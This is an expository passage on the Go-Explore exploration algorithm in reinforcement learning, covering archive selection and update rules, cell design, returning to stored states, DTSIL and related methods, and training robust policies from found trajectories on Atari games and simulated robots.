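If cells record position, the program can also check which neighbouring squares are missing from the archive. A cell with a missing neighbour is probably at the edge of the explored area. In the 2021 runs of Montezuma's Revenge with domain knowledge, each missing neighbour to the left or right added 0.1 to the weight, and the cell with the most keys at its location gained 1. The program then divided the weight by 10 for every level the cell was behind the furthest level reached. This also reduced the time spent exploiting a bug in earlier treasure rooms. On Pitfall, no such addition improved much on $W$ alone.

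*TopoExplore* (Carlson, 2026) looks for gaps in the archive on a larger scale. If visited cells form a ring around an unvisited region, the region may be a room whose door the agent has missed. The program gives the cells on the ring extra weight that grows with the size of the region. Each attempt from a cell reduces that cell's share, and once the program has used up its attempts from every cell on the ring, it treats the region as sealed.

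The extra weight counteracts the dilution in the example above. Carlson proves that under the 2019 rule, the chance of entering an enclosed room in the next burst has an upper limit that shrinks as the archive grows. The new rule keeps a roughly constant share of selections on the rings. It found the goal in 167 of 189 test worlds, compared with 152 for ordinary Go-Explore. Where both succeeded, the median number of steps fell from 186,000 to 126,000. Carlson designed the test worlds, and many have enclosed chambers, which suit the method. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent seldom surrounds a room before entering it, and the new rule did not raise the score.

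The selection rule is easy to swap because the rest of the loop does not depend on it. *Dual-Scale World Models for LLM Agents Towards Hard-Exploration Problems* (2025) describes several of these methods as a single procedure that selects a state uniformly at random, by visit count, by domain knowledge, or by asking a language model which looks promising.

### Replacing one route with another

For each cell, the archive stores a trajectory from the start of the game, a saved copy of the game at the end of that trajectory, the score and the number of steps. When the agent reaches a cell, the program applies this rule:

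- If the cell is not in the archive, add it.
- If the cell is in the archive, replace the stored trajectory when the new one has a higher score, or the same score and fewer steps.
- Otherwise, keep the stored trajectory.

Suppose the archived route to a cell scores 400 points in 900 steps. A new route to the same cell replaces it if it scores 500 points in 2,000 steps or 400 points in 850 steps, but not if it scores 300 points in 200 steps.

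The archive therefore optimises score as well as recording visited states. A cell's stored score can rise but never fall. When the agent explores from an improved cell, it starts with the higher score, so it may also improve the neighbouring cells it enters next.

When the program finds a better route to a cell, it does not splice that route into the longer trajectories that pass through the cell. A cell covers many states, and actions that lead from one of them to the next room may fail from another. The longer trajectories therefore improve only through further exploration. To encourage this, the 2019 version resets its count of how often it has chosen a cell whenever it finds a better route there.

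On Pitfall, the 2019 exploration phase with domain knowledge stopped finding new rooms and cells after about 2 billion frames. Its best score kept rising for roughly another billion frames as it found higher-scoring routes to cells already in the archive. The score then levelled off well below the game's maximum, once short bursts of random actions from the stored states no longer found anything better. Reaching a higher score might have required a lower-scoring route that the program had already discarded.

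Changing how cells are defined can change what the archive optimises. In the text-game version, the score is part of the cell, so two routes to the same cell always have the same score and the archive can compare them only by length. The archive also keeps a separate entry for each score reached at a given description, which makes it larger.

Comparing scores partway through a game can also mislead. In the Atari game Skiing, where rewards are negative, a trajectory that has barely begun may have the highest score in the archive because it has lost few points so far. The 2021 version therefore adds a special cell for the end of the episode and takes its final result from that cell.

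The rule doesn't account for how a trajectory earned its points or how reliable it is. If a bug earns more points than ordinary play, the trajectory that exploits it will replace the ordinary one. Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate the reliability problem with a robot that has to cross a busy highway. A bridge is safe but some distance away. If the simulator lets the robot save its progress between cars, the search will eventually find a lucky path straight through the traffic. This path is shorter, so it replaces the route over the bridge, even though no policy could follow it safely when the traffic changes.

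### Where cells fail

The update rule can discard progress when two different places share a cell. Two similar rooms in Pitfall each have a blue pool, a swinging vine, three rolling logs and a scorpion, but the best route crosses one from right to left and the other from left to right. When the agent enters a distant room that looks like an earlier one, the program may assign it to the earlier room's cell. If the new route is longer and scores no higher, the program discards it and loses its only record of how to reach the distant room.

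This is probably why the 2019 version failed on Pitfall without domain knowledge. It found about 22 rooms and no treasure, and after the first 500 million frames it found very few new cells. Once the cells included the room number, the exploration phase reached all 255 rooms. The program gets this number by tracking every room change since the start of the trajectory, so each cell carries some information about the past.

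Finer cells, with 16 intensities instead of 8, helped the agent reach up to 30 rooms, but the number of cells kept growing until the runs exhausted their 50 gigabytes of memory. The first run crashed after about 500 million frames, and none had found treasure. Memory ran out partly because each cell stored a complete copy of the route from the start. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that each cell could instead store only the last stretch of its route and a link to the previous cell. With the adaptive cells of 2021, the exploration phase collected several thousand points on Pitfall without domain knowledge.

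A cell can also leave out something that the screen shows. *Cell-Free Latent Go-Explore* (Gallouédec and Dellandréa, 2022) says that adding key possession to the cells of Montezuma's Revenge increases exploration by several orders of magnitude, but reports no test of that feature alone. If a cell records only room and position, a character that still has a key shares a cell with one that has used it to open a door. If opening the door earned points, the state without the key replaces the state with it, and the program can no longer start from that spot with the key and try it on another door.

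Gallouédec and Dellandréa found that small changes to the grid significantly affected how much the agent explored, even in a two-dimensional maze where only position matters. With small cells, the agent had to visit many of them, which was slow but should eventually have covered the maze. With large cells, it failed to reach some areas because it had visited the cells next to them so often that the program stopped selecting those cells before the agent found the way through.

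### Latent Go-Explore

Gallouédec and Dellandréa designed Latent Go-Explore to remove the need for cells. A neural network, the encoder, turns each observation into a short list of numbers called its latent representation, and the program trains the encoder while the agent explores. In place of counting visits to cells, the program estimates how crowded the latent space is around each state it has reached:

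$$\hat f(s) = \frac{k}{n\, C_d\, D_k(s)^d}$$

Here $n$ is the number of states, $d$ the number of latent dimensions, $D_k(s)$ the distance from $s$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, and $C_d$ the volume of a ball of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions. The formula divides the fraction of all states that lie within that distance of $s$ by the volume of a ball with that radius. A state whose neighbours are far away has a low density and probably lies near the frontier.

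The program then ranks the states from the lowest density to the highest and selects the one with rank $R$ with probability

$$P = p\,(1-p)^{R-1}$$

With $p = 0.01$, the value used for a robot arm, the 100 most isolated states receive about 63% of the selections. Selection depends only on the order of the densities, so errors in their exact values matter less. This helps most in sparsely visited regions, where the estimates are least reliable.

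The agent returns to the selected state by following a learned policy through a series of intermediate goals. The program takes these goals from the trajectory that first reached the state, leaving out points that lie too close together in latent space. Unlike Go-Explore, it does not look for the best known route. An agent that always follows the shortest known route could get stuck in the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, where the quickest way to the bottom of the left ladder is to jump off a ledge, which kills the character. The longer way, down the right ladder, leads to the key.

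The experiments measured exploration alone, with no reward from the environment. In the maze, Latent Go-Explore covered almost all the reachable space within 100,000 steps and did significantly better than Go-Explore. None of the other methods, including agents with an exploration bonus, clearly beat random actions. With the robot arm, Latent Go-Explore again did much better than the other methods, while Go-Explore did only slightly better than random actions and never learned to grasp the object. On Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, Latent Go-Explore visited slightly more cells, based on three runs of each.

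These comparisons are stronger evidence against carelessly designed cells than against cells in general. Gallouédec and Dellandréa wrote their own version of Go-Explore, without domain knowledge or saved game states. For the robot arm, its cells were a simple grid over the positions of the gripper and the object. Ecoffet and colleagues used cells that explicitly recorded touching and grasping, and a different simulated arm learned to grasp reliably with them. Gallouédec and Dellandréa attribute the gap mainly to the careful design of those cells. They also report that on Montezuma's Revenge, Go-Explore with domain knowledge and saved states finds far more cells than either of the methods they tested.

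A learned representation still requires some design choices. Gallouédec and Dellandréa used whichever encoder worked best in each environment. They used a forward model for the maze, an inverse model like the one in the Intrinsic Curiosity Module for the robot arm, and an autoencoder for the Atari games. An autoencoder learns to compress an image and then reconstruct it, so it has to represent anything that takes up much of the picture, whether or not the agent can affect it. It therefore offers less protection against a noisy television than an inverse model does. The method also assumes that every episode begins in the same state, which rules out games that generate a new map each time.

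Fixed cells are still practical when the important features are known. *Providing Rapid Design Feedback for 3D Obstacle Course Games* (2026) uses Go-Explore to search obstacle courses, with a fixed number of bins and one saved state in each.

### Forerunners

The idea of recording known states and exploring outward from them goes back at least to E³ (Explicit Explore or Exploit), an algorithm that Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh published in 2002. E³ keeps a table with an entry for every state. Kearns and Singh noted that this becomes unworkable in problems with very many states, which need to be grouped in some way. Ecoffet and colleagues describe Go-Explore as a similar algorithm that handles such problems by grouping states into cells.

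Two other forerunners come from evolutionary computation, where a program improves a population of candidate solutions by changing them randomly and keeping some of the results. Novelty search, by Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, favours candidates that behave differently from those in an archive, whether or not they are closer to the goal. MAP-Elites, by Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune, sorts candidates into bins by behaviour and keeps the best performer in each bin. Lehman, Stanley and Clune later helped invent Go-Explore, whose update rule closely follows that of MAP-Elites.

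The main difference is that MAP-Elites typically stores policies, while Go-Explore stores visited states and the trajectories that led to them. To try something new, MAP-Elites changes a policy at random and runs it from the start, so a change that alters the end of a run may also ruin the beginning. Go-Explore extends a stored trajectory, which leaves the earlier steps unchanged.

Rapidly-exploring random trees, a method for planning movement that Steven LaValle introduced in 1998, also keep an archive of states and the paths to them. The program picks a random point in the space of possible states and tries to extend the tree towards it. This works when most points are reachable, as they often are for a robot moving across a floor. In an Atari game, almost every random arrangement of pixels is a screen the game can never produce, so a random target gives the search little direction. Go-Explore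 instead selects only states it has already reached. Random trees also don't group similar states into cells, so they can fill up with near-duplicates.

Go-Explore resembles the graph searches that route planners use, such as Dijkstra's algorithm. A route planner can stop considering a junction after checking every road that leaves it. Go-Explore discovers connections by acting at random, so it can never rule out undiscovered exits from a cell, which is a good reason to keep every cell's selection weight above zero.

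Some earlier planning methods could also restart the game from a saved state, but this was not enough by itself. UCT, which simulates many possible futures before choosing each move, scored 0 on both Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall. It replans from scratch after every move and keeps no lasting record of the states it has visited. Fractal Monte Carlo, a planner that favours unfamiliar states, scored 5,600 points on Montezuma's Revenge. It also replans after each move, and Ecoffet and colleagues observed that it can circle through the same few states until it leaves them by chance.

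## Returning to a stored state

An archive is useful only if the agent can return to the states in it. Go-Explore can do this by loading a saved copy of the simulator, by replaying the recorded actions, or by running a policy that takes the chosen state as its goal. The method determines how much computation each return takes and affects which routes end up in the archive.

### Loading, replaying and walking back

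Loading a saved state takes no steps in the game. It requires a simulator that can export everything that determines what happens next, and enough storage for the copies. If the agent relies on its recent observations, the program has to save those too. For Atari, *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) saved the emulator's internal state and the last few frames the agent had seen. For a simulated robot hand, it saved the joint positions and velocities, the random seed that had placed the objects, and whether the hand had made contact with its target.

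Replaying actions doesn't need a save function, but the environment must be deterministic and start the same way every time. The program must also simulate the whole route again. If the route takes 900 actions and the burst of exploration takes 100, nine-tenths of the simulated steps are used to return to the stored state. Ecoffet and colleagues could have used replay in the 2019 version of Go-Explore because the game it explored was deterministic, but they loaded saved states instead, which cut the number of simulated steps by at least a factor of ten.

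A little randomness can break a replay. With sticky actions, each change of action has a 25% chance of taking effect late, so a route with 20 changes runs exactly as recorded only 0.3% of the time. Some delays are harmless, but many are not. *Memory Based Trajectory-conditioned Policies for Learning from Sparse Rewards* (Guo, Choi and colleagues, 2019) tested an agent that replayed stored actions and then explored at random. In Atari games with randomness, the agent ran into obstacles and failed to reach its goals.

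A goal-conditioned policy receives a goal as an extra input and chooses actions to reach it. It can react to unexpected events, so it needs neither saved states nor determinism. But the agent must take every step of the way back, and the program must train a neural network during the search. In the 2021 experiments by Ecoffet and colleagues, each policy-based run used 16 machines with one graphics processor each, while an exploration run with saved states used a single machine with ordinary processors. Some of this extra work is offset later, because the search produces a trained policy and needs no separate robustification.

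### Policy-based Go-Explore

Ecoffet and colleagues trained their goal-conditioned policy with PPO. In preliminary tests, the policy did poorly when they gave it only the final cell as a goal, probably because such policies struggle with distant goals. They therefore used the stored trajectory as a series of subgoals:

1. List the cells along the trajectory, merging consecutive repeats of the same cell.
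2. Give the policy the first cell on the list as its goal.
3. Count the goal as reached if the agent enters that cell or any of the next nine. Pay a reward of 1, and make the cell after the one it entered the new goal.
4. When the agent enters the last cell, pay a reward of 3 and start exploring.

If the current goal is cell 12 and the agent enters cell 15, it earns a reward of 1 and its next goal is cell 16. If it enters cell 30, nothing happens, because the window covers only cells 12 to 21. The window lets the agent skip small detours in the stored route. The agent also receives the game's own rewards, which the program limits to between −2 and 2.

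The first successful passage through a difficult obstacle is often a matter of luck, and a single example has little influence among millions of other steps. The method therefore adds self-imitation, in which 16 of the 256 parallel actors replay stored trajectories instead of playing. For a recorded action $a$ in state $s$, training minimises

$$L = -\log \pi(a \mid s)\,\max(0, R - V(s))$$

where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy gives to the recorded action, $R$ is the discounted return that followed it, and $V(s)$ is the return the network expected. In the policy-based version, both $\pi$ and $V$ also depend on the goal. If the recorded return was 5 and the network expected 2, training pushes the policy towards the recorded action with a weight of 3. If the network already expected 5 or more, the weight is zero. The agent therefore imitates only actions that turned out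 better than expected.

The policy may also get stuck because it puts nearly all its probability on an action that doesn't work. When this happens, the program raises the policy's entropy, spreading its probability over more actions. A policy network first computes a score for each action and then converts the scores into probabilities. Before the conversion, the program divides the scores by

$$e = 1 + \left(\frac{\max(0, t - T)}{100}\right)^2$$

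where $t$ is the number of steps since the agent last made progress and $T$ is an allowance. On the way back, the allowance is the number of actions the stored route took over the same stretch. During exploration it is 50 steps.

If a policy with two actions gives one of them a probability of 99%, that probability falls to 91% when the agent is 100 steps over its allowance ($e$ is 2) and to 61% when it is 300 steps over ($e$ is 10). Adding randomness only where the policy is failing, rather than along the whole route, reduces derailment. The program ends the episode if the agent is still stuck 1,000 steps after the entropy began to rise.

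### Exploring with the policy

Once the agent has returned, the program chooses with equal probability between random actions and the policy, and uses that choice for the whole exploration step. If it uses the policy, it gives it a new goal:

- a neighbouring cell that is not in the archive, with 10% probability
- any neighbouring cell, with 22.5% probability
- a cell from the archive, chosen by the usual weights, with 67.5% probability

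If every neighbouring cell is already in the archive, the program chooses between the other two options in the same proportions. It sets a new goal when the agent reaches the current one or fails to reach it within 100 steps.

The policy discovered more than four times as many cells as random actions on both Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall. This is a good comparison because the choice between the two methods was random, so both explored from similar situations equally often. They did equally well at the start of training, but the policy did better as it learned skills it could use in many places, whereas random actions have to get past each obstacle by luck. The agent also found about twice as many cells while returning to stored states as it did with random actions afterwards, so returning contributed to exploration.

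These experiments used cells based on domain knowledge, which have obvious neighbours for the policy to aim at. Ecoffet and colleagues did not test the policy-based version with cells made from shrunken images, which lack obvious neighbours. With domain knowledge and sticky actions throughout training, the policy-based version averaged 97,728 points on Montezuma's Revenge and 20,093 on Pitfall, so Go-Explore can explore far into both games without saved states.

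### DTSIL

Guo and colleagues independently developed a similar method, Diverse Trajectory-conditioned Self-Imitation Learning (DTSIL). Its archive works much like Go-Explore's, but it gradually shifts towards the highest-scoring trajectories during training.

DTSIL gives its policy a sequence of states from the stored trajectory instead of one subgoal at a time. An attention mechanism learns which part of the sequence matters at each step. When the agent reaches one of the next few states in the sequence, it receives 0.1 plus a transformed version of any game reward. Otherwise it receives nothing, even if the game gives a reward. After reaching the last state, it explores with random actions.

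An experiment in a small maze shows why it helps to store varied trajectories and not just successful ones. Each of two apples is worth 1 point and a piece of gold is worth 10, while stepping on a rock loses 0.05. An agent that imitated only its highest-scoring episodes kept collecting the apples and averaged 2 points. An agent with a count-based bonus sometimes found the gold but could not repeat the route reliably, and averaged 4. DTSIL, which stores varied trajectories, reached a nearly optimal 8.5. Replaying stored actions did not work well because the agent's starting position varied.

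DTSIL with a count-based bonus averaged 22,616 points on Montezuma's Revenge and 12,446 on Pitfall after 3.2 billion frames. It read the character's location from the game's memory. Ecoffet and colleagues report that policy-based Go-Explore scored about 18,000 points higher on Montezuma's Revenge and 6,000 higher on Pitfall after the same number of frames. They suggest that exploring with the policy and raising the entropy account for much of the difference, but the two methods also differ in many smaller ways.

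Guo and colleagues say they tested DTSIL with sticky actions, but Ecoffet and colleagues say it was tested without them. Ecoffet and colleagues cite the DTSIL paper under an earlier title, so the experiments may have changed between versions.

### Planning Goals for Exploration

Policy-based Go-Explore and DTSIL choose a destination without predicting whether the policy will reach it. Early in training it often won't, and even if it does, a rarely visited state may be a dead end. *Planning Goals for Exploration* (Hu, Chang and colleagues, 2023) chooses a goal by predicting where the agent will end up when it pursues that goal and how much it could discover from there.

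Their agent learns a model of the environment. For each candidate goal $g$, the program runs the current policy inside this model and records the final state $s_T$. It then looks for the goal that gives

$$\max_g \; \mathbb{E}\left[V^E(s_T)\right]$$

Here $V^E$ is the exploration value of a state, the total discounted exploration bonus the agent can expect if it starts exploring there. The bonus is high where several learned models disagree about what will happen next. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the states where the policy might end up.

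The goal doesn't have to be reachable. In a maze with a four-legged robot, the program sometimes gave the policy a goal inside a wall, because trying to reach it would take the robot somewhere worth exploring. The program stopped choosing these impossible goals as the policy and the model improved.

Hu and colleagues tested the method in four simulated environments, with ten runs in each. The agents explored without any task reward and then had to reach goals they had not been told about. On the hardest task, stacking three blocks, the method succeeded about 30% of the time and the others almost never did. In the maze, it recorded about 68,000 states in the farthest area, compared with about 3,000 for MEGA, which resembles Go-Explore because it chooses the rarest states in memory as goals. Both methods used the same kind of exploration policy after returning, so the main difference between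 them was the choice of goals.

Without exploration after the return, success in the maze fell to zero, and it was poor when random actions replaced the learned exploration policy. But returning first did not always help. With a two-legged walking robot, an agent that explored for the whole episode sometimes did better than MEGA and another method, both of which first returned to a chosen goal. The return phase took up half of each episode, so a badly chosen goal could waste a lot of time. Hu and colleagues acknowledge a weakness of planning goals in a learned model, which is that long tasks require long simulations.

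Some later methods keep the return phase and change what follows it. *Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sends the agent to the edge of the explored area and then has the same policy pursue the task's main goal. *Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling* (2026) switches to a policy that imitates demonstrations of the task.

A learned policy can also help exploration when the program returns to states by loading them from memory. *Providing Rapid Design Feedback for 3D Obstacle Course Games* uses a pretrained policy the first time it explores from a new or improved cell, and random actions after that. The game and the policy are nearly deterministic, so running the policy again from the same state would mostly repeat the first attempt.

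### May training use resets and determinism?

The first announcement of Go-Explore started a debate about whether an algorithm should be allowed to load saved states and explore a deterministic version of a game. Ecoffet and colleagues (2019) argue that this depends on the problem. For some problems, only the finished policy has to handle randomness. Most robot learning, for instance, takes place in a simulator because training on a real robot is slow and can damage it. If the final policy is reliable, they see no reason to object to a deterministic search at the start. For other problems, there is no usable simulator, and the agent has to handle randomness while it learns. They propose separate benchmarks for the two kinds of problem and limit their 2019 claims to the first.

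The main objection is that the comparisons were unequal because, as Ecoffet and colleagues acknowledge, most competing algorithms had to handle randomness throughout training. Saved states are also a substantial advantage in theory. Mhammedi and Cohan cite proofs that such states make efficient learning possible in some settings where ordinary reinforcement learning is inefficient. They also note that returning a physical system to an arbitrary earlier state is often impractical. In some environments, even a perfect policy cannot reliably return to a chosen state. In poker, for example, no sequence of actions guarantees a hand with two aces.

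A search can use resets without being deterministic. Mhammedi and Cohan's Go-With-Uncertainty (GowU) loads saved states but keeps sticky actions on during exploration. On Atari, it runs four groups of 32 copies of the game. Each copy repeats a randomly chosen action for a short time, with occasional other actions mixed in. A copy that loses a life restarts from the state of the highest-scoring survivor in its group. If several survivors are tied, GowU picks the one in the least familiar state, as measured by random network distillation.

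After a separate training phase, GowU's policies averaged 196,312 points on Montezuma's Revenge and 101,972 on Pitfall without using domain knowledge to define cells. A search with saved states can therefore score very well without determinism. However, the researchers also relied on other access to the simulator. During exploration on Pitfall, they repeatedly reset the game's 20-minute timer by writing to its memory, though they turned this off for policy training and testing.

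Saved states can also help with practical robot tasks. *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer* (2025) describes training a simulated humanoid to open doors in stages, restarting some attempts from snapshots taken as it entered each stage. The policy reached every stage within about 1,700 training iterations with 100 stored snapshots, but took more than 4,000 with 10. Without snapshots, it failed to learn to grasp the handle because its clumsy early attempts led to collision penalties, so it learned to avoid that stage. The penalties made the reward deceptive, as they do in Pitfall, and restarting from later stages avoided the problem.

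Resets are well justified when a good simulator is available and the final policy faces realistic randomness. They are even easier with language models, where restoring a state only means restoring the earlier text. But a high score achieved with resets is weak evidence that an agent could learn the same task without them. Researchers can make this limit clear by stating that their method assumes resets, as *Bidirectional Voronoi-biased Exploration Curriculum for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does by listing resetting to arbitrary states among its requirements.

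### The busy highway

In the highway example from the previous section, a lucky path through the traffic replaced the safe route over the bridge. Suppose the highway has ten lanes and a burst of random actions gets the robot safely across one lane 10% of the time. If the robot started from the roadside each time, it would cross all ten lanes about once in 10 billion attempts. If the program saves the robot's position and the traffic after each lane and restarts from there, it needs about ten attempts per lane, or about 100 in total.

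Once that crossing has replaced the bridge route, the demonstration used in the training phase depends on one pattern of traffic. In the next episode the cars are in different places, and the robot may not be able to tell from what it sees which movements are safe.

Ecoffet and colleagues argue that a learned return should make this outcome much less likely, because the robot has to start from the roadside in new traffic every time. If the best possible policy survives each lane half the time, it crosses all ten lanes about once in 1,024 attempts. The bridge works almost every time, so the robot is much more likely to cross that way and learn to use the bridge.

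This does not rule out a lucky crossing. A long training run could include many thousands of attempts, and one success would be enough for the usual update rule to replace the bridge route. Ecoffet and colleagues therefore suggest recording how often the policy manages to return to each cell, and keeping the old route until the policy can follow the new one reliably. They did not build this safeguard, because Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall did not require it, and they left designing and testing it to future research. The highway is a thought experiment, so neither part of the proposed remedy has been tested directly.

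As a remedy for searches that load saved states, they also suggest running the search many times with different random seeds and using the results to estimate which routes are reliable. The program would have to try each route from the beginning in new traffic. Counting how often a route appears would not be enough, since every run could find its own lucky path through the same ten lanes.

Random traffic during the search would not solve the problem either if the program still saved progress between lanes. With a method like GowU, a few copies of the robot would survive each lane by luck, and the others would restart from a survivor's position. Having to repeat the whole journey under new conditions protects against lucky routes, but not against a bug that works every time, because the policy can learn to use the bug as reliably as a legitimate route.

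## Training a reliable policy from found trajectories

A search that loads saved states produces a recorded list of button presses. Sticky actions can break even a short recording, and Go-Explore's recordings are long. The Pitfall recordings that Ecoffet and colleagues eventually used average 8,304 actions. If a recording of that length changes action once every 20 steps, as the search does on average, it contains about 400 changes. With sticky actions, they would all take effect on time in only about one attempt in $10^{50}$. Some delays are harmless, but a recording this long still has little chance of working.

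Go-Explore therefore has a second phase, robustification, which trains a neural network to score at least as well as the recording with randomness added to the game.

### The backward algorithm

For this phase Ecoffet and colleagues adapted a method that Salimans and Chen had designed for human demonstrations. It requires a simulator that can restart from any point in the recording:

1. Place the agent in a state near the end of the demonstration.
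2. Train it from there with PPO, which makes actions more likely when they lead to better returns than expected, and limits how far each update can change the policy.
3. Count an attempt as a success if the agent earns at least as many points as the demonstration did from the same state onward.
4. When enough attempts succeed, move the starting point slightly earlier. Salimans and Chen set the threshold at 20%.
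5. Repeat until the agent starts at the beginning of the game.

To learn to fetch the first key in Montezuma's Revenge, the agent starts right in front of the key, where one jump is enough. Later it starts halfway up the ladder, then in front of the skull, then on the rope. At each stage it has only one new thing to learn, because it can already do the rest. Salimans and Chen also tried moving the starting point on a fixed schedule, but found that on difficult tasks it was crucial to wait until the agent succeeded from one starting point before moving to the next.

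Their demonstration, recorded with a tool that let them rewind the game and correct mistakes, scored 71,500 points in about 15 minutes. The trained agent scored 74,500 in about 12 minutes, but its average score fell to 10,000 with sticky actions and to 8,400 when it took a random action 1% of the time. No-ops at the start of the game made little difference. Working backward through a demonstration is therefore not enough to make a policy robust. Ecoffet and colleagues kept sticky actions on throughout this phase and added no-ops whenever an attempt began at the start of the game.

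### One demonstration or ten

The method was unreliable even on Montezuma's Revenge. Salimans and Chen report that some of their runs never converged. In 2019, Ecoffet and colleagues trained policies from single recordings that completed the first level, and only 40% of the attempts succeeded.

A search can easily produce more demonstrations, so the researchers changed the algorithm to use ten at once. Each attempt starts from a randomly chosen demonstration. Each demonstration has its own starting point, which moves back independently, and training succeeds once any of the ten starting points gets close to the beginning of the game. The researchers also lowered the success threshold to 10%. Of 100 search runs without domain knowledge, 57 completed the first level. The researchers took one demonstration from each of these, formed five groups of ten and left seven unused. All five training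 runs succeeded, and the resulting policies completed the first level in 99.8% of tests.

Five runs is a small sample, but the improvement is about what we would expect from more chances alone. If each demonstration had an independent 40% chance of working, at least one in a group of ten would work 99.4% of the time. The result is therefore weak evidence that the demonstrations help one another, but it is a good reason to supply several.

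Training sometimes diverges after finding a good policy and ends with a bad one, so the program saved a copy of the network about every 13 million frames. The researchers tested between 10 and 50 of the most advanced copies from each run. They then retested the best one and reported only the second result, so that a lucky first test would not inflate the reported score.

In 2021, Ecoffet and colleagues added an eleventh, empty demonstration that starts the agent at the beginning of the game. Before the starting point of any real demonstration had moved all the way back, this sometimes produced a policy that beat human players.

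### How policies beat their demonstrations

PPO maximises the agent's score, so the agent can leave the demonstrated route. Discounting also favours faster routes. With the discount factor of 0.999 used in 2021, a 200-step detour reduces the present value of every later reward by about 18%. Ecoffet and colleagues saw policies drop unnecessary moves, such as visits to dead ends, that the search had left in the recordings.

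A policy can also continue past the end of its demonstration. The Montezuma's Revenge recordings made with domain knowledge ended when the third level was completed, but policies trained on them completed 49.7 levels on average, because later levels are nearly identical to the third. The human demonstration used by Salimans and Chen scored more points than any of these recordings but did not finish the third level, which may explain why their agent did not continue in the same way.

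In the 2021 version, the agent copies its demonstrations to some extent. Ecoffet and colleagues added the self-imitation method from the previous section, which further helps the agent find a good route, but the main objective is still the score.

Training on randomized versions of the 11 Atari games tested raised the average score above that of the search on seven of them, and more than doubled it on Centipede. The score stayed at the maximum on Freeway and fell on the other three, including Gravitar, where it dropped from 13,385 to 7,588. The comparison somewhat favors the policies because the search figures are averages over individual runs, whereas each policy trained on recordings from ten runs and could follow the best of them.

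### What the training costs

Ecoffet and colleagues were surprised that training a policy took more computing resources than finding a trajectory. The table gives their 2019 averages. Each training run used 16 graphics processors, while a search used none.

| Task | One full search run | Training one policy |
|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge, no domain knowledge | 1.2 billion frames, 1.1 days | 4.35 billion frames, 2.4 days |
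| Montezuma's Revenge, domain knowledge | 0.6 billion frames, 3.1 days | 4.59 billion frames, 2.6 days |
| Pitfall, domain knowledge | 4.0 billion frames, 7.8 days | 8.20 billion frames, 4.5 days |

The search has to get past an obstacle only once before saving its progress, while the policy has to get past it repeatedly under varying conditions. Each training attempt also gets longer as the starting point moves back along the trajectory. Training takes more computation per step as well, because it runs and updates a neural network, while the search chooses actions at random.

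But training one policy takes several demonstrations, so a comparison of search and training frames should include all the search runs needed to produce them. Without domain knowledge, 57% of search runs completed the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, so collecting ten successful demonstrations takes about 18 runs, or 21 billion frames. By that count, the search used nearly five times as many frames as the training, though on cheaper hardware. For most games in the 2021 experiments, ten searches took 20 billion frames and training took 10 billion.

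For the simulated robot arm, training used far more frames than the search did. One search of 20 million frames supplied all ten demonstrations, and training then took up to 2 billion frames in the successful runs. Ecoffet and colleagues found that continuing the search after the first success shortened the demonstrations and made training easier. Of 200 training runs, 198 produced a reliable policy.

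### Pitfall and the scale of rewards

The backward algorithm failed on the best full-length recordings from Pitfall. Ecoffet and colleagues tried it five times in 2019, each time with a recording from a different search, and the starting point never got close to the beginning of the recording.

They suspect the game's near-identical rooms were the cause. The search could tell these rooms apart because its cells included the room number, but the policy's only input is the screen. The policy's network has a memory that could in principle keep track of the route, but the backward algorithm starts the agent in the middle of the game without showing it the earlier rooms, so it has little opportunity to learn to use that memory.

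Training succeeded with shorter demonstrations. The researchers cut every trajectory in the archive from 18,000 actions to 9,000, picked the one with the highest score and cut it again just after its last reward, so that training would begin right before a reward. All ten training runs produced policies, which averaged 59,494 points, compared with 45,643 for the best demonstration.

Length may not have made the difference, since the full-length attempts used one demonstration each and the shorter ones used four. On Montezuma's Revenge, going from one demonstration to ten had been enough to turn frequent failure into success. The researchers say they had no time to try several full-length demonstrations together.

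Pitfall also required a change to the rewards. Atari agents commonly train on rewards clipped to the range −1 to 1, so that the same settings work across games. A treasure in Pitfall is worth 2,000 to 5,000 points, while a penalty can be as small as 1 point. Suppose a route collects a 4,000-point treasure and takes three 1-point penalties. Its true score is 3,997, but its clipped score is −2, which is worse than the 0 an agent would get by standing still. Ecoffet and colleagues instead multiplied all rewards by 0.001, which gives this route 3.997 and keeps the rewards in proportion.

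A rule meant to save time caused a similar problem. The program normally stops an attempt if the agent's score is lower than the demonstration's score 50 steps earlier. If the demonstration loses a point at step 20, an agent that copies it exactly also loses a point. At step 50, the program compares the agent's score with the demonstration's score at step 0, before the loss, and ends the attempt. The researchers therefore allowed the agent's score to be up to 250 points lower.

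The 2021 version of Ecoffet and colleagues sets the multiplier automatically:

$$m = \frac{10}{\mu_V}$$

Here $\mu_V$ is the average size of the discounted return still to come, measured at every step of the demonstrations. If that average is 2,000, the multiplier is 0.005 and a 4,000-point treasure becomes a reward of 20. An ordinary agent cannot calculate the average before training because it has not yet found the rewards. In this method, the search has already found them, and reward size does not affect how it compares trajectories.

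### What robustification keeps and discards

The backward algorithm checks only how many points the agent earns, not how it earns them. This seems to have two consequences, although both are inferred from the algorithm and no experiment has tested them directly.

Training should fail on routes that depend on luck. In the ten-lane highway example from the previous section, suppose traffic varies after every restart and even the best policy survives each lane only half the time. With three lanes left, 12.5% of attempts succeed, which passes a 10% threshold. With four lanes left, only 6.25% succeed, so the starting point stops moving back. This rules out the lucky route, but training will not necessarily find the bridge. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest supplying more demonstrations, in the hope that some of them cross it.

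Training should preserve a shortcut that works reliably. If a recording earns its points through a bug, the agent must match that score before its starting point can move earlier in the recording. Unless ordinary play can earn as much, the agent has to learn to use the bug to progress. With discounting, it may then learn to reach the bug sooner. Before training, Ecoffet and colleagues removed recordings that used a known bug, so their results cannot confirm this.

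Policy-based Go-Explore, which also trains with PPO and sticky actions, provides some indirect evidence. On Montezuma's Revenge, Ecoffet and colleagues found that its policy learned to lose lives to get past a hazard or return to a room's entrance faster. Losing a life carried no penalty, and the randomness from sticky actions did not stop the policy from learning this behavior.

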